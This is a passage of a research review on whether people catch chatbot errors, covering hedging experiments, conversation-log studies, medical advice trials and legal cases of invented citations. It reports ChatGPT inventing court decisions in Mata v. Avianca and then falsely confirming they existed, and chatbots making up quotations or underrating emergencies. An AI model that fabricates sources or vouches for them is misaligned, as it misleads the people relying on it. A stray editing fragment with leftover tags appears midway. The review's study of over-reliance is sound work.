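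Hedges also lead people to reject some right answers. In the first-person group, people accepted about 93% of right answers without a hedge and 89% of those with one. They rejected 44% of wrong answers without a hedge and 52% of those with one. Hedging therefore improved people's accuracy by about 8 points on wrong answers and reduced it by about 4 on right ones, so it helps overall only when an answer has at least roughly a 30% chance of being wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are approximate because they come from small differences in a single experiment.

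By this estimate, hedging every answer would make people less accurate if the chatbot was wrong only 5% of the time. Hedging only the answers it is likely to get wrong could still help. Consistent with this, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The error rate above which hedging is worthwhile should be lower when a mistake would be serious.

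| Factor | Effect on accepting right answers | Effect on accepting wrong answers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | Little change overall, slightly lower on hedged answers | Lower | Moderate for overall accuracy, weaker for the split |
| Impersonal hedges | Lower on hedged answers | Possibly lower | Weak |
| Highlighting of uncertain text | Not measured, but trust falls | Not measured, but trust falls | Strong for trust only |
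| Explanations | Higher | Higher | Moderate |
| Relevant links | Probably higher | Lower | Moderate |
| Invented or irrelevant citations | Not measured, but trust rises | Not measured, but trust rises | Strong for trust only |
| Contradictions in an explanation | Not tested | Lower | Weak, from three questions |
| Conversational manner | Not tested | Not measured, but credibility rises | Moderate for credibility only |
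| Using a verification button | Not tested | Not measured, but credibility falls | Moderate for credibility only |
| Warmth | Probably higher | Probably higher | Weak |
| User's trust in chatbots | Higher | Higher | Moderate, but the cause is uncertain |
| User's knowledge of chatbots | No clear effect | No clear effect, but more people find the right answer | Weak |
| Agreement with the user | Unknown | Possibly higher | Indirect only |
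| Organisation's name | Unknown | Unknown | No direct evidence |

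## Conversation logs and observed sessions: what users do after they get an answer

Conversation logs record what people typed to a chatbot for their own reasons and what it wrote back, so any errors are the chatbot's own. In experiments, researchers choose the questions and often plant the errors. But because a log covers only the chat, it doesn't show whether an answer was right, what the user thought of it, or whether she looked it up afterwards.

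### How users reply to an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections covering 2023 to 2025. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public themselves.

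A language model sorted users' replies by whether they asked for support for the chatbot's answer, disputed it or accepted it. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that her bag can weigh up to 10 kilograms. "Where does it say that?" or "Are you sure?" would count as asking for support, and "My ticket says 8" as disputing the answer. If she moved on to the rules about liquids, that would count as accepting it. Biswas and Lin excluded pairs of answers and replies if the answer contained no checkable claim or recommendation, or if the reply didn't engage with it. In 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs, the user asked for support or disputed the answer.

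This questioning was concentrated in some conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. The top tenth included 14.0% of conversations that opened with a technical problem, 12.4% of those that opened with a search for information, and 5.2% of those that opened with a writing task. One likely reason is that users whose program crashes know something is wrong and go back to the chatbot for help, while someone who dislikes a sentence in a letter can just change it.

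Yazan and colleagues also found a sharp division between people who always checked and people who never did. The logs can't show whether the division is between people, because they identify conversations rather than users. Checking in a conversation could be due to a careful person or a troublesome topic.

After disputing one answer, users disputed the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Biswas and Lin shuffled the replies within each conversation to test how much their order mattered. The gap fell only from about 25 points to about 18, so roughly three-quarters of it arises because some conversations contain more disputes throughout. The rest could mean that users become warier after catching an error, or that the chatbot failed to fix the problem the first time.

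### What in an answer goes with questioning

Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for features that might prompt a user to question them. The table shows how each feature changed the odds of asking for support, or of disputing, relative to accepting. A value of 1.10 means that if users asked for support 10 times per 100 acceptances when the feature was absent, they asked 11 times per 100 when it was present.

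| Feature of the answer | Asking for support | Disputing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to check elsewhere | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The 0.96 could be due to chance, and the row for web addresses comes from a simpler model. None of the figures shows that a feature caused the reply. For example, links probably don't make people argue, but users who had already demanded a source may have been more likely both to get a link and to keep arguing.

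Uncertain wording made little difference in the logs, although people in the medical experiment reported searching the internet more often after a first-person hedge. But the experiment used conspicuous phrases such as "I'm not sure", while the word list for the logs also included ordinary qualifiers such as "may be". By that list, 62% of Grok's answers contained uncertain wording, and users can easily ignore a warning that common. Users may also respond to a hedge by searching elsewhere, which the logs would not record.

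Users' reactions varied with the task. In technical conversations, they were slightly more likely to ask for support after uncertain wording (1.08) but less likely to dispute the answer (0.86), perhaps because a tentative diagnosis gives them less to contradict. When people were looking for information, a refusal nearly tripled the odds of a dispute (2.93), though many of those disputes may have been complaints about getting no answer rather than objections to a factual error.

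Overall, the features of an answer poorly predicted whether the user would question it. A model that used only those features to predict the type of reply had an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A model that used the topic, the purpose of the first message and the position in the conversation reached 0.59, and one that used all of these inputs reached 0.62.

Users often had little in the chat to check an answer against. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers mentioned an outside authority, such as a report or "research", while 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address. The 31.9% came from a word search that sometimes picked up phrases that weren't appeals to authority. A small check by hand suggests that the true figure is nearer 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

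Links may seem rare partly because the records omit some of them. Only 0.5% of the answers from Perplexity contain a web address, and the saved files don't always include the sources that a chatbot displayed beside its text. Many of the answers also predate the spread of web search in chatbots. The 1.33% is therefore a poor estimate of how often today's chatbots give links, but the logs show that an answer can sound well sourced without giving the reader a link to open.

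### Why 28.7% is not a detection rate

A detection rate is the share of *wrong* answers that users notice. Biswas and Lin didn't grade the answers, so the 28.7% is a share of all answers, right and wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers were wrong and users questioned 29. Those 29 could include all 20 wrong answers, which would be perfect detection, or none of them. If users had picked answers at random, they would have questioned about six of the wrong ones.

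text's absence of any, so none needed changing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Users are sometimes wrong when they dispute an answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 real exchanges. One user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the accurate replies as propaganda. Another, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the chatbot until it made something up, and caught the fabrication. Twelve of the 50 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those 12 responses had at least one error. In two cases, users who had a choice of responses picked the one with the most errors.

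Comparing models also suggests that users don't question answers mainly because the answers are wrong. If they did, the weaker model should have had the higher rate, but in WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of the answers from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.8% of those from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, a more capable model. The higher rate for GPT-4o isn't good evidence that users have become more careful, because people may have used the two models for different tasks.

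Chat logs don't include any checks that users make outside the chat. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they compare AI output with other online resources. When Yazan and colleagues recorded such checks, the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened, so people who checked mostly found their own sources. In a chat log, someone who did this and then asked their next question would count as having accepted the answer.

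Biswas and Lin also had to leave out any answer that got no reply. This excludes every conversation with only one question, as well as the last answer in longer conversations, which is often the one the user acts on. The data therefore leave out people who spot an error and close the window, and people who believe a false answer and leave satisfied.

The labels add further uncertainty. One person checked a sample of messages without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on 89% of those it had labelled as requests for support, 92% of the disputes and 81% of the acceptances. Labelling errors at those rates could alone put the true figure anywhere from about 26% to 42%, depending on what the mislabelled messages really were. Nobody has measured how often a second person would agree with the first.

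Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures, such as false statements or replies that missed the point of the request. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

That 79% overstates the share of failures that users missed. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign of a problem was 50%. Some of those users may have noticed the failure and given up, since the most common pattern was an abrupt end to the conversation.

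Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old single messages to newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to reply. The test is good evidence that chatbots fail less often than they did, but it provides almost no information about whether people have become better or worse at noticing failures.

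### Finished products and polished output

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) suggests that people question a chatbot's output less when it is a document, program or interactive tool than when it is an ordinary reply. The company analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all held with Claude during one week in January 2026. A Claude model recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours at least once in a conversation. The table gives the three behaviours that involve judging Claude's output.

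| What the user did | All conversations | No finished product | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 21.0% | 15.8% |

In the 1,209 conversations where Claude made a finished product, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and about 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning than in other conversations. These are relative drops of 40% and about 20%. With that many conversations, the differences are too large to be due to chance.

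ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) mistakenly reports the size of the fall as the share of users who question AI output. The correct figure is 13% of conversations, not users.

Users questioned the reasoning less often in these conversations, but they were more likely to explain their goal (64% against 49%) and to specify a format (43% against 28%), so they didn't put in less effort overall. They also asked for more revisions, which should have raised the rate of questioning. Across the whole sample, users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with revisions and only 3.2% of those without.

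One explanation is that users have less reason to doubt a document or program that looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some of these products, such as the layout of an app, and that users may test the product elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Testing elsewhere is a strong explanation for programs, because running the code is usually a better check than asking Claude about it. It is weaker for written reports, because opening a report doesn't reveal a false figure in it. Anthropic didn't publish separate figures for code and documents, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

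Anthropic is also studying its own customers and using its own model to assign the labels, and its report doesn't include how often those labels were right. The company has a commercial interest in how skilled its users appear and how much people trust Claude's output, but it prominently published the fall in questioning, which is an unflattering result. It acknowledges that its sample probably leans towards early adopters. The data from the week in January are meant as a baseline for later comparisons, so they can't show whether people are checking more or less than they used to.

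### Novices making charts with ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed people making charts with ChatGPT and then assessed the results. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 with no training in data analysis or design, and gave each three tasks and a dataset about films or cars. One task was to show a film investor which genres perform better. Participants worked for as long as they liked, then wrote down three to five findings from their charts. The researchers planted no errors.

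Three researchers with experience in chart design found an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart in the 178 charts ChatGPT produced. The most common were missing units, badly chosen labels and axes that didn't start at zero, which can make a small difference look large. The researchers judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 hard to get anything useful from. ChatGPT didn't identify any of those 42 as faulty, although it suggested an improvement in 30 cases.

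Participants were nonetheless fairly confident in the results (3.73 out of 5) and satisfied with them (3.93). One called the output "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws each. Eight of the 20 based their trust on how clear the charts looked. Several others said they were sceptical of ChatGPT, but across all 60 sessions the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data, mostly by asking ChatGPT how it had done a calculation.

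Users could not see some errors in the chart itself. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings over time that were almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. Someone looking at only one chart would have had no reason to suspect that the trend depended on that choice.

Participants wrote down 11 false findings, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from badly designed charts. A search for copied errors would miss this form of over-reliance, because the user draws the false conclusion herself from a flawed chart. Charts are also hard for a novice to check, because she would normally test a claim about the data by looking at the chart, and here the chart itself may be wrong.

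When participants saw a problem, they often couldn't fix it. Of their 16 attempts to tidy up a cluttered chart, 11 failed. One person asked for a small adjustment that "completely wrecked the entire chart". People who took more control by specifying the design or questioning the output didn't get charts with detectably fewer flaws than people who left the decisions to ChatGPT. All the unusable charts came from sessions in which people took more control, partly because they asked for designs that couldn't work and ChatGPT went ahead anyway.

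The study probably makes novices look somewhat worse at noticing errors than they are. Specialists consider a missing unit a flaw, but a reader may already know that a film's budget is in dollars. The count of three covers only attempts that participants typed to ChatGPT, so it omits anyone who silently compared a chart with the data. The participants had nothing at stake, and most of the 20 were students. They might also have seen fewer errors with other chatbots. When Lee and colleagues gave the participants' opening requests to Gemini and Claude, Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 flaws and Claude's averaged 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first attempts.

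### How the logs compare with the experiments

Both kinds of evidence suggest that people can stay confident while receiving bad answers. The chart-makers rated flawed work highly, and people in Shaw and Nave's experiments stayed confident when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Both also suggest that doubt alone is not enough to catch errors. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, some people who suspected an error asked the chatbot to resolve it, and the few chart-makers who tried to verify their data mostly used ChatGPT to do so.

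In the logs, users accepted 71.3% of checkable answers. That figure includes correct answers, which people ought to accept, so it can't be compared directly with the roughly 80% of wrong answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Evidence | What the researchers counted | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with planted errors | Final answers that repeated the error | Wrong answers shown to people |
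| Biswas and Lin | Requests for support and disputes | Checkable answers that got a relevant reply, right or wrong |
| Potts and Sudhof | Overt signs of a problem | Conversations with a failure of any kind |
| Anthropic | Fact-checks or questions about reasoning, at least one of either kind | Conversations with several exchanges |
| Lee and colleagues | Typed attempts to verify data | 60 sessions, most with several flaws |

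Shaw and Nave's experiments probably understate how many errors people would catch at home, because they used puzzles with tempting wrong answers and limited outside help. The logs can undercount caught errors because they leave out checks made outside the chat, but they can also overcount them by including objections to correct answers. Researchers can't adjust one set of figures to match the other without knowing which answers were wrong and what users did next.

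## Evidence from medicine and law, where mistakes are costly

Studies in medicine and law provide some of the information missing from the chat logs, such as which answers were wrong and sometimes what people did with them. Doctors can agree in advance on what a patient with certain symptoms should do, and researchers can check whether a court decision exists. Mistakes in both fields are also serious enough that a short check is usually worth making.

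### Who asks chatbots about their health

A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026 found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults had asked a chatbot for medical advice. The higher June figure doesn't show that use rose, because the June survey listed specific purposes, and people may not think of having a lab result explained as getting advice.

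Among these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful. Satisfaction ratings like these are weak evidence that the answers were right.

In a February and March poll of 1,343 adults by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year. Of those users, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of the 16% of adults who had asked about their mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Young people were less likely to follow up about their physical health. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about it and 21% had asked and not followed up, so nearly six in ten young users did not see a doctor or other provider about their question.

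These figures don't show how many people accepted bad advice. Someone with a broken ankle will go to hospital whatever the chatbot says, and someone with a cold may be right to stay at home. The people most at risk are probably the 16% of adults who used AI to help decide whether to seek care. If a chatbot wrongly reassures them, they may never see a doctor who would correct the mistake.

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked what they read, and 30 (48%) said they had followed the advice. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%.

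About half of the people who used search engines had cross-checked the results, and 63% had followed the advice they found. These figures don't prove that people are more careless with chatbots. Participants reported on the whole year, and nearly all of them had used search engines, mostly to look up symptoms and illnesses. A third of the chatbot users had asked about fitness, and someone who asks one question about stretching has little reason to check the answer.

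None of the checks that chatbot users described to Yun and Bickmore involved a doctor. The users had mostly searched Google or read established health websites. KFF's much higher figure for follow-up visits may therefore include many people who saw a doctor about their illness without thinking of the visit as a check on the chatbot.

In a second poll, in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were very or somewhat confident that they could tell true AI health information from false, compared with 51% of everyone else. The share of adults who used AI for health that often had risen from 17% to 29% in two years. KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few people verify what they read, but its questions about verification covered only social media.

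### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative experiment on medical advice, a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, after the team circulated an earlier version called *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

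The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the make-up of the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios with symptoms, medical history and details of the patient's life. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action for each scenario.

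The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. Everyone then named any conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance, seeing a GP or treating the problem at home. The press release *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (Nature Asia, 2026) gives the number of scenarios per person as ten, but the team's dataset contains 1,800 chatbot conversations, or about two for each person who used a chatbot.

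The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | Over 40% | About the same as with the models |

People with chatbots were worse at naming the condition than people without them, and no better at deciding what to do. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that the difference in naming the condition was statistically meaningful (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

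The models' own errors explain more of the second result than of the first. When given the complete scenario, the models named a relevant condition almost every time, but accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when a person did the asking. They recommended the wrong course of action 44% of the time even with the complete scenario, and having a person ask lowered accuracy by only another 12 points. Even with perfect communication, many people would still have received bad advice about how urgently they needed help.

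### Where the information got lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in about half of the failures, the participant had left out important symptoms, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. One participant described severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. With those details, it would probably have suggested gallstones, the right answer.

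In other conversations, GPT-4o's advice depended on how people worded their symptoms. Two people had a scenario describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told her to get emergency help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room.

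Bean told the newspaper that "very small words make very big differences". "Suddenly" is an important word here because sudden onset is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed. The second user left out the most useful fact in the scenario, probably without knowing it was useful, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

The models rarely asked users questions. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the trial's longest conversations with a method for judging how well doctors talk to patients. The models were polite but did badly at structuring a conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. One participant, after describing months of abdominal pain and recent vomiting, asked twice whether she needed to be seen that day. Both times the model replied that it could find no information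 on the question. These were unusually long conversations about only two scenarios, so they may contain more problems than most.

Participants also had trouble using the chatbots' replies. The chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants didn't always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer, as a GP who worked on the trial explains in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Bean and colleagues found that replies frequently mixed good and poor suggestions. A participant given four possible conditions had only her own judgement to rank them.

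The person with gallstones received a reply that was reasonable given what she had typed, whereas in the experiments with planted errors, the chatbot states something false that the user may or may not catch. A reliable medical website would have confirmed that indigestion can cause stomach pain. To find the mistake, she would have had to ask whether the answer fitted her own case, and that depended on details she didn't know were important. The participants who overlooked a correct diagnosis made the opposite mistake, under-reliance.

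Testing the models alone would have missed nearly all of these failures. Given the full scenario, the models failed to name a relevant condition 5% of the time, so the formula for accepted errors would predict at most five failures per 100 questions, even if users believed every answer. The trial found more than 65 failures per 100. For medical questions, the formula's error rate has to be measured on what users actually type, and even then the formula doesn't count correct answers that users ignore.

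One obvious weakness of the trial is that nobody in it was ill. A person with a real headache knows how it began without having to find it in a written scenario, and she has more reason to keep asking questions. But participants had the relevant facts already selected for them, while a real patient has to choose from everything she has felt that week.

### Newer models

The models in the trial were among the best available in late 2024, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the one it supplied. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that its newer models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. No later trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with the chatbots people used in 2026.

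*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment that ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as people do with ordinary chatbots. The other four kept asking for more information, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted the list as right if the first five included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a health professional.

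The versions that asked questions were right in 72% to 78% of cases and were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. This supports the Oxford team's view that a good part of the problem comes from what users leave out, and that a chatbot can help with this. People also seem to like such questions. In a blinded experiment reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful than one that didn't.

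But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people did after reading it, so their experiment can't show whether users still overlook the right diagnosis. They also counted the first five diagnoses, while they describe the Oxford scores as covering the first three, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a professional, and there was no comparison group without AI.

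Other research tests newer systems without involving users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, also published in *Nature Medicine*, put 60 written cases to the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice changed much more often when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

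A reply to that test, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes some of the failures to how the researchers posed the questions. That is plausible, given how much wording mattered in the Oxford trial. If so, a better score in another format wouldn't show how well the tool works with real patients.

Medical training doesn't fully protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a model's help. The researchers didn't tell them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false answers, much as Skitka's students did with their monitoring aid.

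### Mata v. Avianca

In law, most of the evidence comes from court cases in which someone got caught. In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck and injured his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late.

One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions to support the argument that the deadline had been on hold while Avianca was bankrupt, and it supplied several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it in March 2023 without checking the cases.

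Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the decisions. The judge, Kevin Castel, couldn't find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text of the opinions, and he and LoDuca gave the court what it produced. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It said yes, and that the others were in the main legal databases.

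In Mata v. Avianca, two lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023, Judge Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day because it had been filed too late. Castel did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but he found that these two had acted in bad faith because they stood by the cases after the court and the other side had questioned them.

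The effort of checking can't explain this mistake, since looking up a case name in a legal database takes a minute or two and the lawyers stood to lose their reputations. Schwartz testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could invent cases, so he saw no reason to check. When doubts arose, he took them to ChatGPT itself, as some participants did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. ChatGPT was only three months old when LoDuca filed the brief, and lawyers who file invented cases today have had much more warning.

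### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries concern fake citations. The database contained about 500 decisions in autumn 2025 and had passed 1,000 by spring 2026. More than half involve people representing themselves, and most of the others involve lawyers.

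People without lawyers may be worse at catching errors, since many can't use the paid databases in which a lawyer would look up a case. But the entries can't establish this, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. People who represent themselves also often face a lawyer who will look up every case they cite, so their errors may be more likely to come to light. The entries do show that lawyers don't always make a check that takes a minute, despite their training, their duty to the court and the threat of a fine.

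Other professionals have published invented quotations. In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article about misbehaving AI because it attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer, quotations that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh noticed that he had never said them. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A legal academic in Sydney had spotted the false references.

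### What a collection of cases leaves out

Each of these cases is an error that the user missed and someone else caught. Charlotin's database does not include fake citations that lawyers found and deleted before filing, or those that nobody noticed.

Suppose ChatGPT gives a group of lawyers 100 fake citations. The lawyers catch 60, opponents and judges catch 10, and nobody notices the other 30. Only the 10 caught by opponents and judges would reach the database. If the lawyers caught none, opponents and judges caught 10, and nobody noticed the other 90, the database count would still be 10, even though the lawyers' detection rate would be zero instead of 60%.

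The database also doesn't include the total number of filings that people prepared with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. If 1,000 filings were bad, that would be one in 1,000 out of a million, but one in 20 out of 20,000. The growth in the count is weak evidence that lawyers have become less careful. More people may be filing invented cases, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for them since 2023, and people are more likely to tell Charlotin about new decisions now that his database is better known.

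A systematic search gives a better idea of how common such errors are than a collection of complaints, which cannot provide a rate. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* describes a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* that reported over 4,000 invented references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026, or roughly one for every 600 papers. The search included papers written without AI, and "paper mills" that sell fraudulent research may have contributed some of the fakes. Authors, reviewers and editors had all let the invented references through.

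### Why these errors came to light

Courts are unusually good at exposing fake citations. The opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes, the judge reads the same document, and both can search a nearly complete record of past decisions. A citation is also very specific, so if nobody can find the case under that name and number, it almost certainly doesn't exist.

Even in court, these checks work less well for other errors. If a chatbot describes a real case wrongly, a search will still find the case, and only someone who reads the decision will notice the problem. Much legal work never reaches an opponent who might check it. A will may sit in a drawer for 30 years, and a tenant who gets bad advice about her rights may simply move out. If neither side in a small dispute has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to spot an invented case.

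Published writing is less protected against errors because someone with the right knowledge has to read it to catch them. Shambaugh knew what he had said, and the academic in Sydney knew his field well enough to doubt the references, but an invented statistic has no author who could object to it.

Private medical advice from a chatbot has almost none of these protections. Nobody argues the other side, no one else reads the chat, and the result is hard to interpret. Most headaches go away, so a person whose chatbot wrongly told her she had a migraine will usually recover and conclude that it was right. If she gets worse, her doctor will treat the illness but may never hear about the chatbot. Advice about diet, money and family disputes has the same problem. The scarcity of documented cases in these fields is therefore not evidence that mistakes are rare, nor does the large number of cases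 in law show that lawyers are more careless than other people.

### What users would have done otherwise

Collections of errors also leave out the benefits. Courts don't write opinions about a self-represented woman who found the right form with a chatbot's help. To judge whether the chatbot left her better off, we would need to know what she would have done without it.

People use AI for health information partly because they lack money, time or access to care. Among people who had used AI for health, KFF found that 19% gave being unable to afford a provider as a major reason, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Eighteen percent had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 14% of recent users said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit and 27% said they didn't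 want to. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week told reporters that she asks a chatbot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for (PBS).

When a doctor isn't available, a chatbot should be compared with a search engine, since most people who can use one can use the other. The Oxford trial made this comparison with 2024 models, and chatbot users were no better at deciding where to seek help and worse at naming the condition. The argument that chatbots help people who can't reach a doctor therefore needs evidence that newer models do better than a search, and so far no trial has provided it.

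The trial covered only one use, though, in which participants started with symptoms and had to work out what they meant. Someone who asks what a term in her lab report means or what to ask at her next appointment has less to leave out, because she can paste in the text. A doctor has often seen the result too and can correct a misunderstanding later. Chatbots may well be more useful for these tasks than for diagnosis, but neither the surveys nor the trials measure whether people end up with a correct understanding.

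In court, a person without a lawyer may have no good alternative to a chatbot. It can help her turn a muddled complaint into a readable one, which may help her a great deal even if one citation is wrong. But a fake citation also burdens other people. The opposing lawyer bills a client for hours spent looking for a case that doesn't exist, and the judge has less time for everyone else. As in Huang and colleagues' model of a worker and an employer, the person using the chatbot could sensibly decide that more checking wouldn't benefit her enough, even though the court needs her to check more.

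## Trials of ways to help people catch errors

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab of whether people learn to spot false information just by using chatbots. If they did, the problem would shrink as they gained experience. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and AI had generated the fake ones. Participants then discussed the same items with a chatbot running on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

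Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Participants who started with the wrong judgement changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. But the benefit didn't carry over to new items. Unaided accuracy straight after the chat was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the drop was on fake items. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any chat, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

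MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes the 15-point drop as a fall from the level before the study began. The drop was measured from the end of one session to the end of another, so the study gives little evidence that people lost a skill they had before it began. They may have become less watchful just after using the chatbot, or tired of the task by the third session. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

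The study also gave participants very little practice. Each person discussed 12 news items from a pool of 49. The researchers had removed six other items because the chatbot got them wrong, so participants had almost no chance to practise catching its mistakes.

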